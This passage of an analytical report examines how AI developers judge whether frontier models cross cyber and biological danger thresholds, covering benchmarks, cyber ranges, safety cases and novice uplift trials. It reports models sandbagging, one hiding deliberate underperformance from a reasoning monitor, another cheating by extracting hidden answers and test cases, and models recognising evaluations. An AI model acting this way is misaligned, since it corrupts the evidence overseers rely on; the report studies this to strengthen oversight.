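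A failure on the weak test can still tip the decision against the control if p started between 6.7 and about 11 per cent. A failure on the strong test would do so if p started anywhere up to about 38 per cent. A failure on the weak test therefore cannot justify inaction when there was already substantial reason for concern, which is when the result matters most.

Three independent failures on the weak test would bring p down to 4.8 per cent, but repeating the test with the same poor prompts would lower p less, because the failures are then hardly independent.

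The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives two further reasons why a capable model might fail: it may refuse the task or deliberately underperform. The Forum advises testers to put in as much effort as the relevant attackers realistically would, and to use versions of the model with fewer safety restrictions. It also suggests treating a result as valid for only a limited time, because techniques keep improving after a model's release.

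### Why the trigger must come before the danger

Even a perfect test helps only if the company has time to act on the result. Suppose a measured capability doubles every 4.7 months, and testing and building new controls take six months. In that time the capability grows by a factor of 2^(6 ÷ 4.7), or about 2.4. A company that wants its controls ready when its models reach the dangerous level must start when the capability is at 1 ÷ 2.4, or about 41 per cent, of that level. The safety margin is the gap between this starting point and the dangerous level.

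Each further delay requires a wider margin. A company that tests only once every six months could notice almost six months late that a model has reached the trigger. It would then have to plan for twelve months in total, which lowers the trigger to 17 per cent of the dangerous level. Weak elicitation also requires a wider margin. If testers bring out only 70 per cent of a model's true ability, they should act when their measurements reach 29 per cent of the dangerous level.

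*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models such delays by deriving the likelihood that testers will detect a crossing as capability rises, and the expected lag before they do. An average lag of two months, added to the six in the example, would lower the trigger to 31 per cent. The model leaves out false positives to keep the mathematics tractable, so it cannot estimate how many false alarms an earlier trigger would cause.

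The calculation assumes steady growth on a scale where a doubled score means doubled capability, such as the length of task a model can complete. It doesn't work for a test marked out of 100, where a model at half the dangerous score might be far from half as capable. Growth can also come in jumps. This uncertainty is a reason for a wider margin, at least where introducing a control too late would be far worse than introducing it too early. Koessler and colleagues similarly favour a larger margin where the harm is more serious and irreversible.

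Faster testing would narrow the margin only a little. According to the Frontier Model Forum, detailed tests of a model near a threshold take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the findings need further investigation. Building controls would therefore probably take up most of a six-month delay, and a company can start building them before it has a test result.

### Acting when nobody can rule out a crossing

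Companies usually adopt a standard of proof instead of stating a break-even probability. A very cautious standard is to act as soon as they cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI did this with Astra on 7 August 2026, and developers have made similar precautionary designations for biological weapons. Bloomberg Government reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was already planning on the assumption that new models could pose a "high" risk.

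The best argument for this standard is that a needless control wastes C, while a missed crossing exposes the company and everyone else to a loss that may be many times larger. Acting on doubt also protects the company while testing continues. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same reasoning at an earlier stage, when developers choose which models to test in depth. They may err towards including too many because missing a harmful capability is worse than doing extra testing.

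A company can almost never completely rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. After a model fails the strong test, the chance that it has crossed is still 2.9 per cent, and a company that acted on that chance would spend $80 million to prevent $34 million of expected loss. Ruling out a crossing also gets harder as models improve, as Anthropic found with its AI research threshold in early 2026. Precautions could then become permanent, and they would restrict many people with good uses for the model, including those who defend computer systems.

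A company can meet much of this objection by stating how much doubt is enough to change controls and when it will test again. A director can question an estimate of at least 7 per cent but would find it hard to argue with "cannot rule out". Setting a date for further tests also gives the company a chance to remove a control it no longer needs.

### Waiting for confirmation

Waiting makes more sense when a control is expensive. If the control cost $600 million and the other figures stayed the same, the break-even would be 50 per cent. The initial estimate of 20 per cent would not justify the control, but a pass on the strong test would, because it would raise p to 60 per cent. A second, independent pass would raise p to 90 per cent. Confirmation also makes an announcement more useful to outsiders, because banks and hospitals would have good reason to stop listening if developers kept declaring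 crossings that proved mistaken.

Waiting for confirmation leaves the model with weaker protection while the testers work. If thieves copy the weights during that time, confirming afterwards that the model crossed the threshold won't get the weights back.

A company can shorten the delay by preparing its controls in advance and switching them on once it confirms that a model has crossed the threshold. If the total delay fell from six months to one, the trigger in the earlier example could rise from 41 to 86 per cent of the dangerous level.

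Whether developers can wait for confirmation that a model has crossed a capability threshold depends on when the danger begins. The Frontier Model Forum points out that attackers with few resources usually need wide access to a model before they become a serious concern, so developers can deal with that risk closer to release. But a model that acts in unexpected ways, deceives its testers or attracts sophisticated thieves can be dangerous during development. Waiting for confirmation is therefore reasonable for filters on a public product, but a poor standard for isolating the model and securing its weights.

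### Requiring a safety case throughout

With thresholds, a developer normally continues until it has evidence of danger. It could instead continue only when it has a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses the established definition of a safety case as an argument that must rest on a body of evidence and be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Safety cases are already used in healthcare, high-rise buildings and cars that rely on machine learning, and engineers keep working on them throughout a system's life.

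*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For a model with strong hacking skills, a company's objective might be to keep the added risk of a major attack below a stated limit. The company might argue that its filters stop attackers from getting useful help, and offer as evidence that experts it paid to bypass the filters had failed. The scope might be limited to customers' use of the model through the company's own service. A thief with a copy of the weights could remove the filters, so the case would not show that the model is safe if its weights are stolen.

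This approach has two advantages. A lack of evidence no longer counts in the company's favour, so poor testing can only hold a model back. A safety case also remains useful after a model crosses the threshold, when everyone agrees that it could cause harm and the dispute is about whether the safeguards work or whether the model would use its abilities harmfully.

For less capable models, safety cases are similar to thresholds, because a developer can argue that a model is safe if it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. Existing safety frameworks already make this argument implicitly. In the example, failure on the strong test might support the argument, but failure on the weak test would not, because p would still be above the break-even.

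The main drawbacks of safety cases are that they take time and are difficult to do properly. They can become long documents that analyse both a whole system and its components. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. (In this kind of training, a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success.) But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI was asking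 for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and it acknowledged that its new requirements slowed releases.

There is a real danger that a company's own staff could write a persuasive safety case for almost any model, though a company that relies on thresholds also interprets its own test results. *Safety cases for frontier AI* argues that setting out an explicit argument helps to stress-test a risk assessment, and reviewers can challenge a written argument step by step. This safeguard works only if someone other than the writers reads the case and has the power to reject it.

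A safety case also has to define "safe enough", which requires choosing a tolerable level of risk. One built on OpenAI's undefined phrase "sufficiently minimize" would leave that level unspecified.

### Cheap controls and costly ones

A company doesn't have to apply the same standard of evidence to every control. With L and r as before, a control that costs $2 million breaks even at about 0.2 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for the $80 million control and 50 per cent for the $600 million one. Weak evidence may be enough to justify keeping fuller logs or giving access only to essential staff, but cancelling a major product needs much stronger evidence.

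However, a $2 million control that prevents only 1 per cent of the loss breaks even at a probability of 10 per cent, so it needs stronger evidence than the $80 million control does. Such controls may tempt companies because they are easy to announce.

How strong the evidence must be also depends on whether the decision can be reversed. If a company can lift a control after the next round of tests, it needs to justify the burden only until then. If it cancels a product, it accepts the full loss on the evidence it has today. Leaving a control out can be just as irreversible, since nobody can recall weights that thieves have copied. This is a strong reason to protect weights early, even on weak evidence.

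The Frontier Model Forum applies similar reasoning to releases. A developer that can quickly change or withdraw a model can learn from limited use and still step in. This works much better for harm that builds gradually than for harm that is sudden and severe.

OpenAI held back its largest planned training run in August 2026 on preliminary evidence, despite the high cost. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company first wanted to gather "more evidence of alignment" from smaller-scale work. Doubts about Astra alone might not have justified the delay under the expected-loss rule, but the earlier break-in by OpenAI's agents had shown that the existing controls could fail, which raised the expected loss from continuing. The delay was also easier to justify because it was reversible.

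Boards can settle much of this before testing begins. For each control, they can ask management what probability would justify it, which test results would raise the estimate to that level, and what evidence would be enough to remove the control.

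## What benchmarks, simulated attacks and expert tests show

Testers have three main ways to find out what a model can do in cybersecurity. They can run a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. They can have specialists set the model to work on real software and judge its output. Or they can put it on a practice network, called a cyber range, and measure how far its attack gets. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview went through tests of these kinds in 2026, and some of the results are much stronger evidence than others that a model has crossed a threshold.

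### Benchmarks

Astra's score of 100 per cent came from ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs web pages' code in Chrome, Edge and several other browsers. For each flaw, testers give the model the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it, and the model must turn the flaw into a working attack. Software then checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running commands the attacker chooses. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) grades progress this finely because earlier benchmarks often counted a crash as success, and crashing a program is much easier than taking it over.

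In May 2026 the task was still hard for most models. Lee and Brumley gave nine models three attempts at each of 41 flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, took full control with 18 of them. None of the eight public models took full control with any flaw under the same conditions, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did once when the testers ran it in OpenAI's own coding tool. By September Astra had achieved the maximum score, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The results aren't strictly comparable, since OpenAI allowed five attempts and used its own infrastructure, but these differences can hardly explain such a large jump.

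The score is good evidence that Astra can turn known browser flaws into attacks, as criminals do to target people who are slow to install updates. It is much weaker evidence of the skill with zero-days that the first condition of the Critical threshold requires. V8 on its own also has fewer layers of protection than a complete browser.

OpenAI had good reason to worry about contamination. In one task Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that one. The result might be just as useful to a real attacker, but it partly reflected Astra's memory rather than the skill the testers wanted to measure.

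The 20 flaws in OpenAI's replacement set are also in V8, but they became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's launch materials, gives success rates of 39.0 per cent for Astra and 11.5 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, Astra used about 75,000 tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, while Sol used nearly 140,000. These figures are for Astra with the wider access that OpenAI gives approved defenders, not for the standard public version. The two zero-days that Astra found during this test are harder to attribute to memory, since nobody had published them.

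The fall from 100 to 39 per cent shouldn't all be attributed to contamination, because the two figures seem to count different things. On ExploitBench, a flaw earns full credit if any of five attempts succeeds. The 39 per cent looks like an average over single attempts, since 39 per cent of 20 flaws isn't a whole number. If every attempt had a 39 per cent chance, at least one of five would succeed 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92 per cent, of the time. The real figure would be lower because some flaws are harder than others, but the two scores would still be closer if they were counted the same way. Astra's success rate was more than three times Sol's, and that comparison is safer because both models faced the same recent flaws.

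OpenAI also ran other benchmarks. The table combines Penligent's figures with OpenAI's own for Sandbox Bench.

| Benchmark | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Attack V8 through 41 known flaws | 100% | 78.5% |
| Replacement set | Attack V8 through 20 recent flaws | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym | Attack various programs, V8 and Linux through 869 known flaws | 42.4% | 30.3% |
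| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in two browser engines | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 pieces of software similar to those in OpenAI's internal systems | 45.5% | 4.5% |

Astra's lead ranges from 6 points to 41, so a director who saw only one of these rows could conclude that the new model was slightly better or vastly better, depending on the row. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Astra's SRE-Bench score rises to 99.2 per cent if testers count the best of four tries. Sandbox Bench is probably the most relevant to the Critical threshold because all but one of its flaws were zero-days. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on this software alone because other layers of protection surround it.

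### Expert assessment

In most security research that uses AI, a human expert suggests where to look, contributes ideas and stops the model from following dead ends. When OpenAI's specialists tested Astra on real, widely used software, they could supervise for safety and check the results, but they were not allowed to guide the model in these ways. Astra received a goal, the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents.

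One target was a hardened browser. After 29 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws and built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

The other target was a hardened operating system. There Astra found several unknown flaws and within 12 hours had an attack that took it from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine. (OpenAI's announcement describes an attack that combined several of the flaws, while the system card describes one that used a single flaw. The outcome is the same.)

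These results fit the first condition of the Critical threshold fairly well, though not word for word. Astra clearly produced working, severe zero-day attacks. It is slightly less clear whether it did so "without human intervention", because people chose the targets and, in the browser test, noticed the missing protections and had the model try again. The intervention in the browser test seems minor, since an attacker would have supplied the official version at the start.

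The evidence matches the word "many" least well. OpenAI describes two successes from "several" such tests and gives no count of failures. One verified success shows that a model can break a particular target, but showing that it can break many requires a success rate over a range of targets. The zero-days in V8 and Sandbox Bench add some breadth.

There is less evidence for the second condition, new attack strategies carried out from start to finish. The browser attack needs someone to open a file, and the operating-system attack needs an account on the machine, so each is a large part of an attack on an organisation but not all of it. OpenAI also didn't claim that either strategy was new. The designation therefore seems to rest mainly on the first condition, which is enough under the framework.

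Irregular, an outside company, also tested Astra on real products. The main test in its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34. Astra's successes included taking over a widely used database system and altering text messages on an up-to-date phone without the required permission. On a separate set of ten long, multi-stage attack scenarios, Astra succeeded at least once on nine, and its average success rate was 59 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for Sol.

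Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 63 per cent of the Easy ones, 30 per cent of the Medium and 39 per cent of the Hard, but none of the seven in the Elite group. Sol had done slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, so predicted difficulty is an unreliable guide to how models perform. The Elite group is also very small, and a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each challenge would fail all seven about 6 per cent of the time.

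Irregular concluded that Astra's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of a hardened browser and operating system. When Astra attacked a browser component in Irregular's test, the testers had switched off one of the browser's main protective layers. The difference may partly be due to effort, since OpenAI let Astra spend 41 hours on one browser with dozens of helpers, and partly to the two companies meaning different things by "hardened". On the published evidence, Astra can defeat strong defences given enough time and computing power, but nobody has shown that it does so routinely.

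### Simulated attacks

After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to explore the organisation's network, move between machines and reach whatever is worth stealing or damaging. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a range that simulates a company network, to test this. A full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

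AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) and published the results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, along with a result for GPT-5.5. The table gives exact 95 per cent intervals, calculated here from the counts. Each is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result.

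| Model | Published | Attempts finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

Ten runs of each checkpoint are too few to establish that the newer one was better. If the two were equally able and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about 37 per cent of the time. A real improvement is still likely, because the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

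Equal success counts don't show that two models are equally good, either. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* fairly summarises AISI's tests by describing the two as similar, but with three successes each, one model could easily be twice as reliable as the other. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 31 per cent.

Ten runs can establish that an attack is possible. A model that only sometimes works is enough for an attacker who can try again. Even at a success rate of 7 per cent, the lower end of the interval for three successes in ten runs, ten independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success.

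With so few runs, counting the steps a model completes is more informative than counting only full completions. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. But testers still need to check where a model stopped. Mythos Preview also failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

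The ranges are easier than most real targets. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders are watching, and the ranges lack the defensive software that many companies run. The model is also not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts.

This could make a large difference over a long attack. If defenders had a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of catching and stopping the attacker at each step, the chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed would be 0.95³², or about 19 per cent. A success rate of 60 per cent would then fall to about 12 per cent. A model that was easier to detect would do worse, while one that learned to avoid detection might do better. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It plans to add monitoring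 and live incident response to future ranges.

### Why a score can be too low or too high

A model may score low only because the testers stopped too soon. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured how results change when models can use more tokens. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Extra tokens don't always help much. Raising the budget tenfold added about 12 points on a difficult mathematics benchmark, but nearly doubling it on a software engineering benchmark added only 0.3 points.

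Newer models usually made better use of large budgets. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate a new model's capabilities more than an older model's, and make progress look slower than it is.

Test results depend on instructions as well as effort. Lee and Brumley repeated their tests with coaching, which meant sending the model short messages during a run, such as telling it to submit what it had so far. With coaching, GPT-5.5 reached the middle stage of an attack on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. No single set-up gets the best results from every model, so a tester who wants to rule out a capability has to try several.

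How testers count refusals can also determine whether a score passes a threshold. On one set of biology questions, Astra scored 63 per cent as marked, but 90 per cent if refusals counted as correct. OpenAI's indicative threshold was 80 per cent. OpenAI used the 90 per cent figure as a cautious upper bound.

Contamination, by contrast, raises scores, and it can come from the test environment as well as from training data. In another of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick out working proteins without knowing how many there were in each group. Some early versions of the model used a label that the testers had left in the test environment to work out that there was only one. OpenAI has since retired that test. Using recent software flaws and private test material reduces the problem, but the flaws stop helping once a new model's training data includes them.

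Test results are also harder to trust when a model can tell it is being tested. METR (2026) saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment while it worked. A model that recognises a test could behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do badly to appear less capable (sandbagging).

OpenAI tested whether it would notice if Astra deliberately underperformed. When it told Astra to do so on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberately wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret. These results are evidence that Astra can hide its abilities when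 told to, but not that it does so unprompted.

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, weakens any finding that a model is below a threshold. For example, OpenAI decided that Astra had not reached the company's High level for AI research, and that decision depends partly on Astra not having held back. Sandbagging doesn't threaten the finding that Astra is Critical in cyber, because a model can break into a browser only if it has the ability to.

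A test is saturated when models score too highly for it to distinguish between them. For this reason, OpenAI retired two cyber benchmarks that it had used to assess its High level. ExploitBench is probably saturated too, since a model much stronger than Astra would also score 100 per cent. Scores can rise quickly. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time. A saturated test can still show that a model has reached a given level, but not how far the model exceeds it.

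### How a scoring rule moved a result

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026 METR tried to estimate this for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it used its trial submissions to expose the hidden tests used to mark its work.

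METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond reliable measurement |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same model and the same runs. If time horizons double about every four months, the choice of rule makes a difference equal to roughly a year and a half of progress. The interval becomes so wide when the cheating is left out because this removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

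The right scoring rule depends on what the reader wants to know. If the question is whether Sol can do a week of honest software engineering, cheating should count as failure. But the lower figure this produces should be less reassuring to a board worried about a model escaping its restrictions, because finding a way around the test is itself a sign of that skill.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

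### How fast cyber capability is growing

AISI also measures time horizons for cyber tasks, but with a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which means growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. In the earlier example of a six-month delay, using the eight-month estimate would raise the trigger from 41 to 59 per cent of the dangerous level.

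Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster growth, partly because its tasks had become too easy. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

AISI could calculate a horizon only because it limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that there was no point where their performance clearly dropped. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but it makes them understate what every recent model can do. The human completion times are also somewhat uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks, relied on estimates for the rest, and had few timings for the longest tasks.

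The 4.7-month doubling time doesn't depend on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's separate tests of software engineering imply a similar doubling time, 4.2 months by AISI's calculation. So the evidence for rapid growth is good, though the exact rate is uncertain.

However, a doubling time can't be used to predict when a model will cross a threshold. OpenAI doesn't define any of its conditions for Critical in hours, and a model that completes longer exercises on undefended systems doesn't necessarily improve as much against defended ones. AISI says its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

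### What independent replication adds

The simplest replication is to run the same test again. If another team gave the first Mythos Preview checkpoint ten more attempts at The Last Ones and also saw three successes, the interval would narrow from 7–65 per cent to 12–54 per cent. Narrowing it to about ten points either way would take around 80 attempts. But more runs reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. A hundred runs on an undefended network would not show how the model performs on a defended one, and if a second team used ExploitBench, the same contamination would affect its results.

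Replication is more useful when the second team uses different tasks. Irregular used challenges that OpenAI had not designed and confirmed the large improvement from Sol to Astra. It also reached a more cautious conclusion than OpenAI about hardened targets. OpenAI's own tests could not have produced that disagreement, which a board can ask about specifically.

Outsiders can check some results much more easily than others. Lee and Brumley published their code and the public models' run records, so anyone with access to those models and enough money can repeat the work. Outsiders cannot yet repeat OpenAI's browser test because OpenAI is sensibly withholding the product's name and the details of the attack while systems may still be unpatched. For now, the best independent check comes from the software's maintainers, who received reports of the flaws and can tell whether they are real and were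 previously unknown.

Outside testers also depend on the developer for access, and sometimes for permission to publish. METR signed a confidentiality agreement to test Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information, and that the review did not change its conclusions. It acknowledged that OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, and cautioned readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

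## What trials with people show about biological thresholds

Biological thresholds depend on what people can do with a model's help, whereas a browser attack works or fails regardless of who launches it. OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern people with only basic training. A quiz score shows only what the model knows, so to decide whether a model has reached either threshold, a developer has to measure uplift, or how much the model helps such people.

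On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 laboratory troubleshooting questions from the non-profit SecureBio, models working alone have scored much higher than novices with a model's help. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of the test, novices with a model's help scored 28 per cent, and recent models alone scored 55 to 61 per cent. Part of the gap between the novices and the models may exist because the novices used older models.

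Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks are now too easy to reveal anything about new models, although some hard ones are still informative.

Giving people written tasks comes closer to the real question. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. *Novice Uplift?*, a sceptical commentary, points out that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 17 per cent, so most answers were still wrong. The study also didn't require anyone to handle living cells. The best evidence on that is a randomised laboratory trial, which assigns the model by chance so that the two groups should otherwise be alike.

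### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

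The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main measure, which the team registered before the trial began, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus).

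| Measure | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

On the main measure, the group with models did slightly worse. Of the other results in the table, only the last was statistically significant, and it leaves out the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. There were other signs that the models helped. Participants who had them grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

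Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that a novice with an AI model is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical such task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The team had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered measure.

### Why the result is not a verdict

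The main comparison is based on nine successes, and two more in the group with models would have put that group ahead. The ratio of success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6 per cent of novices succeed with the internet alone, the true figure with models could therefore be between about 1.6 and 17 per cent. The pooled estimate is also imprecise, with an interval that includes a 26 per cent reduction in success, no effect and more than a doubling.

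The team had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates it observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its finding of no significant difference is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, but poor evidence on whether the models gave a smaller amount of help that would still matter.

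It is also unclear whether the trial overstates or understates the risk. The team supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't require participants to join the steps into one project, which made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. But participants had only four hours of training in using models, and 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded a photograph for advice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

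### What has changed since 2025

The trial tested Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and other models from that summer, with GPT-5 available only for about the last two weeks. Its results don't cover later models, and there is some reason to think those would help more.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks that concentrates on the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 participants with access to models as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them finished, so poor manual skill looked like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that 27 people had worked from a wrong design in their last attempt, and four more had used a wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41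 per cent) finished.

Bad advice from the models therefore explains some of the failures. It may explain fewer than these figures suggest, because the people who arrived at a workable plan were perhaps also better at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

*BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026), a benchmark on planning similar work, reports less dramatic results. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, produced an acceptable full protocol in 27 per cent of attempts and left 14 of 50 tasks unsolved even after ten attempts. Most failures came from errors that an experienced molecular biologist would routinely check for but a novice probably wouldn't. A model may well have stopped making particular mistakes from 2025 and still fail to put a whole plan together. A repeat with 2026 models would probably find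 more uplift, but nobody can say how much.

No randomised laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to be public. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote a plan for reconstructing a virus with help from either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing one. The result was not statistically significant, and no one tried the plans in a laboratory. Because the trial compared Beam with another model, it could show only what Beam adds to a risk that Kimi K3 may already have raised. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

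### Designations made without such proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a month before the Active Site trial began. Its policy at the time required stronger protections unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below a threshold. Anthropic applied them to Opus 4, saying it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them.

Part of the evidence was a much smaller trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, gives an uplift of 2.53 times for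 Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. It lists no test of statistical significance for either figure, and the uncertainty must be wide with groups this small. Anthropic also used virology tests and experts who probed the model.

Anthropic then tightened security around the model weights to resist sophisticated non-state attackers. It also added classifiers that block dangerous exchanges in real time, backed by slower, more powerful ones that look for attempts to get around them. Some approved users could get a version without the blocking.

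OpenAI made a similar precautionary designation in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. It said it lacked definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The designation triggered the safeguards OpenAI requires at that level, including training to refuse dangerous requests and automated monitoring of conversations. That month, the Future of Life Institute compared Anthropic, OpenAI and five other developers, and listed no human uplift trial for OpenAI or the other five.

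By 2026 Anthropic had taken a firmer position on CB-1, its threshold for known weapons. It judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably reached CB-1 because the model could give specific, usable information that might save even experts considerable time. In June it treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but decided that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

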